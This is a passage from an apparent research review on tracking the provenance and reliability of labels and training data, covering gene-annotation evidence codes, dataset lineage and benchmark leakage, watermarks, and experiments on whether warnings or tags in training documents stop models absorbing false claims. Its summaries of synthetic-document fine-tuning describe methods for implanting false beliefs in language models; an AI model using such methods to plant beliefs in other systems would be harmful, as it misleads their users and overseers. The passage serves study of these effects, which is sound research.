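The codes also let programs check for circular reasoning. Chibucos, Mungall and colleagues (2014), in *Standardized description of scientific evidence using the Evidence Ontology (ECO)*, explain that a label based on aligning two sequences must include an identifier for the matching gene, and that experimenters must have characterised that gene. A program can follow the identifier and flag any label whose support is another prediction. In the toy protein database described earlier, this rule would have stopped errors from building up, but it would not have removed the program's own 5% error rate, because the check doesn't test whether the match was suitable.

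An evidence code records the type of evidence behind a label but not the quality of that evidence. Chibucos and colleagues point out that quality varies hugely within every type, including experiments. The code is therefore closer to a record of the label's origin than to an estimate of how likely the label is to be right.

### How the unreviewed labels turned out

Many biologists distrust electronic (IEA) labels and leave them out of their analyses. Škunca and colleagues tested this practice by checking what had happened by January 2011 to the labels in a large annotation database's January 2008 release. They counted an electronic label as confirmed if a new experiment supported it, and as rejected if a new experiment contradicted it or the database had removed it. Reliability was the number confirmed divided by the number confirmed or rejected. For example, if a term has 100 electronic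 labels, of which 13 gain experimental support, 12 are removed and 75 stay unchanged, its reliability is 13/25, or 0.52, regardless of how many of the other 75 are correct.

The actual average for electronic labels was also 0.52. Labels that curators had assigned without direct experimental evidence, for example from sequence similarity or a statement in a review, averaged only 0.33. Much of the shortfall came from one group of labels, mainly for mouse genes, that the database had removed after doubts arose about some of the source papers. Without that group, these curated labels averaged 0.58, slightly above the electronic ones.

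Neither number is an accuracy rate, because the measure ignores unchanged labels and treats every removal as an error, even when the database has only become more cautious. The measure may also make labels look more reliable than they are, since the database contains far fewer reports that a protein lacks a function than that it has one. But these problems affect both kinds of label, so the comparison is still good evidence that electronic labels were not much worse than labels based on a curator's judgement without an experiment. The consortium now considers electronic labels accurate but often less specific.

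The electronic labels varied considerably in reliability. Those converted from enzyme codes or from recorded locations in the cell were the most reliable, and those inferred by comparing genes across species were the least. All of them had the same code, IEA, whatever their source. Discarding everything with that code would have removed over 98% of all labels, and the curated labels that remained would have been about as reliable as the ones removed.

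### Where the codes get lost

The database recorded the source of each electronic label in a separate column, but Škunca and colleagues noted that many users and tools ignored that column. They asked for several codes to replace the single code for electronic labels, but the 2023 list still has only one, IEA. The Evidence Ontology has finer terms for the different sources of these labels, but to find the right term, a user has to combine the code with the reference and look the pair up in a mapping file.

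The input to programs that predict gene function often omits the evidence code. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual input as a grid with a row for each gene and a column for each term. An entry is 1 if the gene has the annotation, −1 if the gene counts as lacking the function, and 0 if this is unknown. Experimental results and programs' predictions both become 1, much as "uncertain" X-ray labels became "yes" or "no", so someone who receives only the grid can't tell them apart. Some prediction methods weight the entries by evidence code, and the consortium keeps its dated releases, so a careful user can avoid the loss or repair it.

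### Licences and rehosting

Machine learning has no common tag for recording where individual labels came from, so the best evidence on whether such records survive concerns a simpler one, the licence that governs how people may use a dataset. The Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets for *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the licences they did show were wrong more than half the time. By checking papers and original repositories, the group reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%. Roughly two datasets in five therefore had a licence that the hosting page omitted.

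A licence should be easier to preserve than a tag on each of a million labels, because there is usually one licence for the whole dataset, it matters legally, and hosting sites provide a field for it. The audit is only indirect evidence about whether such tags survive. Some creators never chose a licence, and a volunteer who uploads a copy may be careless about the legal terms but still copy all the data columns correctly.

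### Tracing datasets back to their sources

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, reconstructed the ancestry of datasets used to train language models after their initial training on web text. They started with 83 popular datasets. They used language models to read each dataset's documentation, papers and blog posts and list the datasets it came from, then repeated the process for those datasets. People reviewed the links the models were least confident about. The search ended with 430 datasets and 971 links.

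One of the 83, a mathematics collection called Caco-1.3M, contained 1,672 of the 4,406 problems in Omni-MATH, or 37.95%, although it doesn't list that benchmark among its sources. The problems came through two other collections, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, which drew directly on Omni-MATH. The record that these were test questions was lost along the way, so a model trained on Caco-1.3M could score well on Omni-MATH partly because it had seen the problems. Most of the people who built Caco-1.3M also worked on the lineage study, which suggests that even a dataset's own makers can miss material it inherited from other datasets.

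The percentage comes from matching the problems word for word rather than from the documentation, so it doesn't depend on whether the models read the papers correctly. It would miss any reworded problems. In all, the researchers found leaked benchmark questions in 19 datasets.

The open-instruct-v1 collection contained hidden duplicates. It included one dataset both directly and as part of another, which made 46.48% of its examples redundant. Someone who found the same answer twice in that file might mistake the second copy for independent confirmation.

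The links themselves are machine labels, and some of the details behind them are wrong. The study dates FineWeb to September 2021, but Hugging Face released it in 2024. The method discards any link whose source is newer than the dataset built from it, so dating a dataset too early can remove its true ancestors or admit false descendants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't find undocumented or deliberately hidden sources. The 971 links therefore show what dataset builders disclosed. They also join whole datasets, so they can show that a teacher model rewrote the answers in a collection but not which of those answers anyone checked.

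Even a small rate of tag loss at each reuse compounds over a long chain. Mathematics datasets in the graph were 2.9 links deep on average and general ones about one, and the deepest dataset was nine links down. If 80% of the people who reuse a dataset keep its tags, the tags have about an even chance of surviving three steps (0.8³ = 0.51) and a 13% chance of surviving nine.

### Withdrawn datasets

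When a source turns out to be bad, provenance records show which later datasets it affects. The Gene Ontology's curators can use these records to correct their own database. They removed the doubtful mouse labels, and they have deleted terms whose only support was an article that the journal later retracted. People who downloaded an earlier release still have the old labels unless they update.

Most machine-learning datasets are not kept in a central database from which material can be removed. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of photographs of people. The creators withdrew two of the three, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, in 2019, but researchers kept using copies and derived datasets.

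Continuing to use data from a withdrawn dataset isn't always a mistake. 80 Million Tiny Images labelled each picture with the search term that had found it. Researchers withdrew the collection in 2020 after an audit found offensive labels. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 60,000 pictures taken from that collection, is still in use. Its builders had paid students to check the labels, so it doesn't share the larger collection's main fault. To work this out, a user has to know both where the pictures came from and what happened to the labels afterwards.

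### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it, and outsiders can test whether a finished model can complete it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one. Parts of BIG-bench still got into GPT-4's training data by accident, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

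Unlike a status column, the string sits in the text, so a script like the one that copied only FineWeb-Edu's "text" field would preserve it. But a string at the top of a file would not have helped with Caco-1.3M, because the builders of the intermediate collections took individual problems rather than whole files. A finished model that completes the string has almost certainly seen it, though perhaps in a web page about the benchmark instead of in the benchmark itself. If a model can't complete the string, it may still have trained on copied questions.

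### Marks on generated content

The EU's AI Act now requires a different kind of tag. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output in a form that software can read. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period for systems already on the market that ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule affects text as well as pictures, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its Claude models.

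*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports that an accompanying EU code encourages companies to record the name of the system and its provider, the time, and the type of change made to any existing content. These details would be useful for tracing provenance, but they would not show whether anyone had checked the content. Before the rule took effect, *AI Watermarking* (2026) described marking as limited but growing, and most common for image models.

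Some marks are metadata, which is information attached to a file. Others are watermarks, which are patterns in the content itself. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how both kinds fare on social media. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files had marks that software could detect. The researchers posted them on four platforms and checked a day later whether each platform had labelled them as AI-generated:

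| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 36 of 59 |

An earlier test with three companies' tools found lower rates, including 14% on Instagram, so the platforms seem to be improving. Labelling was less common for ordinary posts. Platforms had labelled 33% of the posts on political and other sensitive subjects that the researchers judged to be deepfakes.

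The next test matters more to anyone who collects training data. The researchers downloaded their posts where they could and looked for the original marks. The platforms had stripped most of them. The ones that survived were those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could read. Google's mark is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels that can survive processing that removes the attached metadata. Only TikTok consistently added its own AI label to the files that people download.

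Once platforms strip provenance marks, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures on a site are AI-generated and 24 of those 30 have lost their marks. If a collector removes the six marked pictures, 24 of the remaining 94 are AI-generated, so the share falls only from 30% to 26%. Yet those 94 pictures may now go into a dataset described as free of AI content.

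Article 50's duties fall on the companies that provide AI systems and on people who publish deepfakes professionally, not on someone who assembles a dataset. A watermark can be hidden in the many word choices of a long answer, but a label such as "positive" or a score of 3 is too short to hold one. The origin of a short label can only be recorded in a separate field, which is the kind of record that people drop most easily.

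### Guessing the source of a text

If the provenance record is gone, a classifier may be able to infer from a text's style which model wrote it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tested this on passages about financial risk from seven language models, before and after other models rewrote them. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Passages | Word-based classifier | Neural network | Classifier also trained on such rewrites |
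|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% | – |
| Translated and translated back | 96.7% | 78.7% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% | 99.8% |
| Restyled to resemble company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% | 99.3% |
| Rewritten to evade detection | 46.9% | 48.9% | 99.6% |

The last column, from a third type of classifier, shows that traces of the original model survived rewriting in a changed form, which a classifier can recognise if it has seen examples. After training on the three other kinds of rewriting but not on restyled passages, that classifier classified 83% of the restyled ones correctly. Someone with an old dataset may not know how its text was processed, and so can't tell which accuracy in the table to expect.

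Even when the classifier was allowed to decline to answer, it still named a single model for 55% of the restyled passages, and about three quarters of those names were wrong. Adding those names to a dataset as provenance records would create another set of unchecked machine labels.

The classifier told generated text from human text much more easily, with nearly perfect results even after rewriting. But the human passages were paragraphs from company filings, while the generated ones were summaries, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell summaries from extracts.

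### Whether knowing the source improves training

Armstrong also tested whether information about the source helps to choose better training data. In each of three successive rounds, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote 160 texts and then trained on the half that a selection rule kept. One rule kept the texts that were hardest for the source classifier to assign to one model. The other kept the texts that were most predictable to a separate reference model. Armstrong measured damage as the rise in perplexity on human-written text, which averaged 7.37 points per round with the source rule, 7.54 with the predictability rule and 7.39 with random selection.

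The gap between the first two rules is well within chance (p = 0.746), but with only five runs per rule, the experiment could have missed a difference that matters. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.5 points per round, a fifth of the whole rise, but only a 16% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. Raising that 16% to 80% would take about 32 runs per rule, given the same variation between runs.

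The design also leaves open whether a provenance record would help. All 160 texts in each round came from the same model, so an accurate record of the source would have been identical for all of them and could not have guided the choice. The rule instead used the uncertainty of a classifier that had never trained on that model's output. A fairer test would mix human text with text from several models and compare selecting texts by their true recorded source, by a classifier's guess, and at random.

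### What a durable record contains

A project on railway timetables has one of the more complete designs for keeping track of labels. Maurischat, Bešinović and Färber (2026), in *LP Mining with LP2Graph*, collect mathematical models for rescheduling trains from published papers and label their parts, for example marking a constraint as one that keeps trains a safe distance apart. Each label's entry in their database contains:

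- the item, the kind of label and its value
- whether a rule, a classifier or a person assigned it
- the confidence
- the versions of the vocabulary, the classifier and the collection of papers in use at the time.

Recording the classifier's version matters because a confidence of 0.9 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.9 from its successor. Version numbers also let people find every label that a faulty version produced. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that earlier versions of a data source may become unavailable, so a version number is only useful if somebody keeps the old version.

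The system needs this record because it trains partly on its own output. Rules label the clear cases, and a classifier trained on those cases labels the rest. The database automatically accepts the classifier's confident predictions and sends any that are doubtful or contradict a rule to a person. The classifier then trains again on everything accepted so far. Maurischat and colleagues recognise that this loop can amplify errors. After each round they plan to score the labels against a separate human-labelled set, and they can return the database to an earlier state if the results get worse. They also log every human decision so that others can replay the process.

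The retraining step gives automatically accepted labels the same weight as labels that a person decided. The database records which labels are which, but the classifier doesn't use that information. It is still much better to keep this information, because someone who later finds a problem can remove the automatic labels and start again. The researchers have not yet reported results on label accuracy, so the design shows what a record could contain but not how well the safeguards work. The design also covers only one team's database, and it doesn't prevent another team from exporting just the items and their values, without the record of how each label was accepted.

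### Following tags into derived datasets

These studies don't measure how often tags on individual labels survive reuse, but doing so would not be difficult. Researchers could start with public datasets that include a score, evidence code or reviewer for each label, then search other public datasets for matching rows. Matching by content would find copies that the documentation doesn't mention. For 200 randomly chosen copies, they would record whether each kept the tag, kept only an identifier that led back to it, or kept neither. The share in each category would have a margin of error of at most seven percentage points. This method would not cover private training sets unless companies ran the same check on their own files.

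A trial could also compare ways of attaching the tag. Creators of new datasets would agree to put it in one of three places, chosen at random: a separate column, the text of each example, or a separate file linked by an identifier. Two years later, researchers would look for copies and check which ones kept the tag. If nearly all copies kept it or a link to it, the main problem would be users who ignore the tags, as with the Gene Ontology's source column. If columns mostly disappeared while tags in the text survived, that would be a practical reason to put a label's status in the text, where the model will read it.

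## Whether models heed status tags in their training data

A tag inside the text reaches the model even if every separate column has disappeared, but training may teach the model the claim without the tag. Training on a document changes the weights so that the document's words become more likely. If every document that makes a false claim opens with a warning, the training loss is

−log P(document | warning).

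This expression doesn't specify what the model should answer without the warning. A model that repeats the claim only after a warning fits these documents as well as one that repeats it everywhere, so it takes an experiment to find out which one training produces.

### Warnings at the top of false documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, usually one at a time. For each claim, they used another model to write 40,000 documents that treat it as true, such as news articles and textbook pages, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some of the 24 claims were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were egregiously false, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

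They count a claim as believed to the extent that the model uses it like ordinary knowledge, and they measured this in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** A model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that its recent training was false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.
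- **Internal activity.** They trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements by the model's internal activity, then applied it to the new claim.

Another language model judged the written answers, and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones, so many of the belief scores are themselves machine labels.

Training on documents without warnings usually produced beliefs that passed these tests, except for the most egregious claims. The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. A short version said the document was synthetic and was meant to make models "believe something false". A longer one also listed which parts were false. Both weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warning and called the documents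 false.

This counts against status tags, because most labelling errors are plausible. A wrong enzyme name usually belongs to a related enzyme, so the error is much more like the golf story than the law of gravity. The rest of the text could outweigh the short warning, which makes up only about 4% of a typical 500-token document. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning did no better on plausible claims.

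Only one change prevented belief in every kind of claim. The researchers put the false story into a chatbot's instructions, told the model to pretend that it was true, and trained on the resulting conversations. Once they removed the instructions, the model stopped presenting the claims as true. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. The model could also have copied the details from its instructions during training without storing them in its weights. But copying can explain at most part of the result, because a similar instruction above ordinary documents weakened belief without preventing it.

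### Editing the gradient instead of the text

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with strongly worded warnings both before and after each document. Two of the tests used about 10,000 documents each. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other described an invented dentist. The remaining tests used 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects, with only six short texts about each. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claims as false:

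| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | – | – |
| Gradient editing | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

With the warnings, the model called the claims fictional about 9% of the time on average, no more often than without them. Penman's summary gives about 91% for gradient editing. The four results in the table average 88%, and a second version of the method, described below, averages 95%. The results for the novelists also show that a model doesn't need thousands of documents to absorb a claim, at least when it knows nothing that contradicts the claim and the learning rate is high.

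The gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would make a document more likely. Penman's method adds a correction to it before each training step. The correction comes from a set of small networks, which together form the editor. To train the editor, Penman used about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 subjects, along with part of an existing collection of false documents, and repeated this procedure:

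1. The base model reads a document together with a statement that it is fictional, then answers questions about it. This is the teacher.
2. A student, which is the same model with a small trainable add-on, trains on the document without the statement, while the editor corrects its gradients.
3. The student answers the same questions with neither the document nor the statement in front of it.
4. Penman's program adjusts the editor to bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's.

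The editor's loss is

KL(student ‖ teacher) on questions about the document + KL(student ‖ base model) on unrelated questions,

where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p) measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p. The second term discourages the student from calling everything fictional. It seems to have worked, because scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests did not fall measurably. Once trained, the editor works on new documents without a teacher, and the finished model doesn't need it.

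The second version of the editor trained models to attribute the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, a real AI safety organisation. When these models rejected a claim about the dentist, they named that source 79% of the time, and they never mentioned it when answering neutral questions. So a model can learn a document's source and leave the source out when it is irrelevant.

In-context distillation, the main alternative, is simpler and did at least as well on the two subjects where Penman tried it. The student model is trained on the documents in the ordinary way and, during the same run, is trained to match a teacher model that has the fact that the documents are fictional in its context. But every new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers. Penman estimated that the 74 subjects in the last two columns would need about a thousand questions, and did not run the test.

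The results come from one author, one model of modest size and one trained editor for each version. Training the editor took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and a different base model or a different message would need a new editor. The editor stops working if the later training uses a lower learning rate than its own training. Most importantly for status tags, somebody has to know which documents to send through it. In the long runs, Penman applied it to the false documents and not to the ordinary text mixed in with them, but nobody can separate the two this way if the tags have been dropped. Both versions treat the documents as simply false, whereas a useful tag might have to convey that a label is 70% likely to be right.

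### Tags that change what a model learns

Some older evidence is much more encouraging. In back-translation, developers training an English-to-German translation system have a machine translate German sentences into English, then use the pairs as extra training data. Only the English input is machine-made, so the system still learns to produce German written by people.

Earlier researchers had found that scrambling the machine-made English improved the results, and they thought the scrambling added useful variety. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that it merely showed the system which sentences were machine-made, so they replaced it with a single reserved token at the start of each one. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

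| Training data | German | Romanian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With untagged machine text added | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With tagged machine text added | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

For French, the same kind of machine text did harm without the tag and helped with it, although this comparison rests on one run per condition. Another test supports their explanation. When they scrambled the human sentences too, scrambling no longer distinguished the two sources and lost most of its benefit. Adding the tag recovered part of that benefit.

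The tag also helped in a later generation. Caswell and colleagues used their improved Romanian system to produce better back-translations and trained again. Scores rose by 0.7 points with tags and fell by 0.1 without them. The same experiment in German showed no gains or losses.

Other translation researchers adopted the idea. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) reports that tagged back-translation improved a competition entry by 1.9 BLEU, though some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the tag.

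These tags are on inputs, however, and a machine label is an output the model learns to produce. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) tested that case by tagging sentence pairs whose output was machine-made. Using these pairs more than doubled the baseline score, but tagging them brought no significant further gain.

A record of origin can also be useful even if the model never sees it. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) describes training on machine-made and human translation pairs in separate stages. This beat tagging by 1.78 points on Vietnamese. Tagging beat mixing the two without tags by 1.88 points on German but made little difference on Vietnamese.

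*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn which tags mark reliable text. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, which gave a name for each alias, and on questions with answers about the person the alias replaced. Each definition began with one meaningless string if it agreed with the answers and another if it did not.

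The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, using both strings but no questions. The model then answered questions better about people whose definitions had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

Their likely explanation resembles Penman's method. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same person. A small training step on the definition moves the weights by −ηg_d, where η is the step size, and so changes the loss on the question by about

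−η g_d · g_q.

The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the definition helps with the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found closer alignment for definitions with the reliable string, even before the model had trained on any of them. They also tried to identify which string an alias had come with from the model's activity while it was answering, but couldn't in the standard format. The tag therefore seems to affect how much the model learns from a definition, without the model needing to recall the tag later.

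Trusted tags could reinforce some errors. In one variation, each string correctly indicated whether a definition was right or wrong only 95% of the time. The model learned wrong definitions tagged with the mostly reliable string more readily than right ones tagged with the mostly unreliable string. If real training data behaves the same way, a "verified" tag on a file that is 95% correct would make a model more likely to learn the remaining errors.

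When asked directly for the person's name, however, the model did best on definitions marked with a third string it had not encountered before. The effect may therefore come partly from discounting the unreliable source rather than favoring the reliable one.

### Source addresses in pretraining

Two studies added tags during the main stage of training, on large amounts of text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%.

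The final training stage without addresses was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout scored only 50.3% when tested without them, so a developer who tags every document could end up with a model that works badly on untagged questions.

Replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so the benefit during training came from showing which pages belong together, not from anything the model already knew about the sites. Real addresses still affected the finished model's answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, it got 60.9% of common-sense questions right after a trivia site's address and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once and don't know how the method works. They also didn't test whether the model was less likely to accept a false claim from a bad site.

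In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested models on facts that vary by place, such as the month in which the school year starts. They trained the models from scratch on news articles, with or without tags giving each article's web address, country and continent. In the main comparison, every model was told the country at test time. The test measured the share of 1,700 question pairs on which a model shifted towards the right answer for each country. Training with tags raised that share from 6.0% to 7.8% (about 30 more pairs) at one billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% (about 47 more) at three billion. Model size made a far bigger difference than the tags, and the models still didn't shift correctly on most pairs.

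### What separates the failures from the successes

In these experiments, length and timing don't fully explain why short tags worked and prose warnings failed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues added their strings after pretraining, and the strings still had an effect. Slocum and colleagues tried a blunt one-line statement that each document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", and it worked no better than the long warning.

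Slocum and colleagues also put a short, meaningless marker at the start of their documents for another purpose. Combined with the ordinary web pages, the marker made the models less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but it hardly weakened their belief in the claim. A consistent tag can therefore affect when a model mentions a claim, with little effect on whether the model treats the claim as true.

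A better explanation is that a tag works when other training examples show what follows from it. Caswell and colleagues' system was also trained on untagged human translations, which showed it how to handle untagged input. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' questions contradicted every definition tagged with the unreliable string. Penman's teacher supplied answers that called the claims fictional, and no warning appeared alongside them. In the failed experiments, by contrast, the only training texts about the claim were documents with warnings.

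The weakness of this explanation is that a large model has already read many examples of what "false" means and still did not heed the warning. Penman cites work by Harry Mayne and colleagues, who named the problem "negation neglect". They found that a model can in principle fit the documents while heeding the warning, but further training tends to push it away from that solution.

The successful tagging studies also set an easier standard. Translation quality and general test scores can improve even if the model uses a tag only to predict the style of the text. Only Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study comes close to testing whether a model discounts an unreliable statement, and it found a small effect in artificial data.

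A fairly cheap experiment could test the explanation. Researchers would train a model on documents that make 20 plausible false claims and all carry the same warning. For ten of the claims, they would add documents that state the truth without a warning. If the model then stopped accepting the other ten claims as well, it would have learned what the warning means. If it stopped accepting only the ten that the new documents contradict, it would have learned only those ten corrections.

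Answering the larger question would require status tags from the start of a big pretraining run. One model would train on text tagged as guessed, reviewed or verified, another on the same text with the tags shuffled, and a third on the same text with no tags. The shuffled tags are a necessary control because Gao and colleagues got their gain from meaningless strings. A fourth model would train without the unreviewed text, since tagging is worthwhile only if it works better than leaving that text out.

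The text would include invented facts, each under a single tag and repeated between once and a thousand times. Other documents would confirm or contradict some of these facts about as often as their tags imply. The test would use only the remaining facts, and its questions would omit the tags. With 2,000 tested facts per tag, a difference in how often the model states them as true would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the model stated "guessed" facts just as confidently as "verified" ones, putting tags in the text would not be worth the effort, and developers would do better to use the record to filter or order the data. The researchers should also check whether the "verified" tag makes false facts harder to correct.

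### Weighing sources while reading

Developers can also give a trained model a text's status tag along with the text, as they might in a search assistant. The model could then act on the tag without having learned anything from it in training, but tests of how models handle sources suggest that they often wouldn't.

For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) generated documents in the style of sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction, and labelled each with its supposed web address. In one task, they gave models only one relevant document, which was untrustworthy, and instructed them to ignore such sources and to decline to answer if they weren't confident. Every model gave the document's answer at least 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. The models did better when a reliable source was also present, and all of them could identify the better sources when asked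 directly. Models that reason at length before answering did clearly better, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same series.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models were barely more likely to change an answer by a larger amount for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving their answers towards true figures but no better at judging sources.

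Some of this insensitivity to the source may be reasonable. A newspaper's general reliability is weak evidence of whether it has the right pupil–teacher ratio for Angola in 1984. But the models' judgement improved when they were instructed to rate the source first, so they had not been using all the information they had.

The clearest evidence that models can spot a problem and still not act on it comes from Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source backed its estimate with an impossible statistic. In one example, a sample of 2,400 customers yields a range of 74.97% to 75.03%, when an honest range would be about 3.5 points wide. They measured the source's influence as

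(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others).

If the other sources average 82%, one source gives 49% and the model answers 60%, the answer has moved 22 of the 33 points toward that source, an influence of 0.67. When a source disagreed with all the others, its average influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 if its statistics were impossible and 0.68 if they were valid. Yet when the researchers showed the model only the claim with the impossible range and asked for a statistical review, it found the flaw every time.

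Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions to check the statistics produce general scepticism instead of better judgement, but their figures for some models are more encouraging. A prompt asking Opus 4.5 to verify that the numbers were consistent lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. For GPT-5.4, a detailed checklist lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and that of valid ones by 0.04. For three of the other four models, the same checklist left the influence of impossible statistics almost unchanged or increased it.
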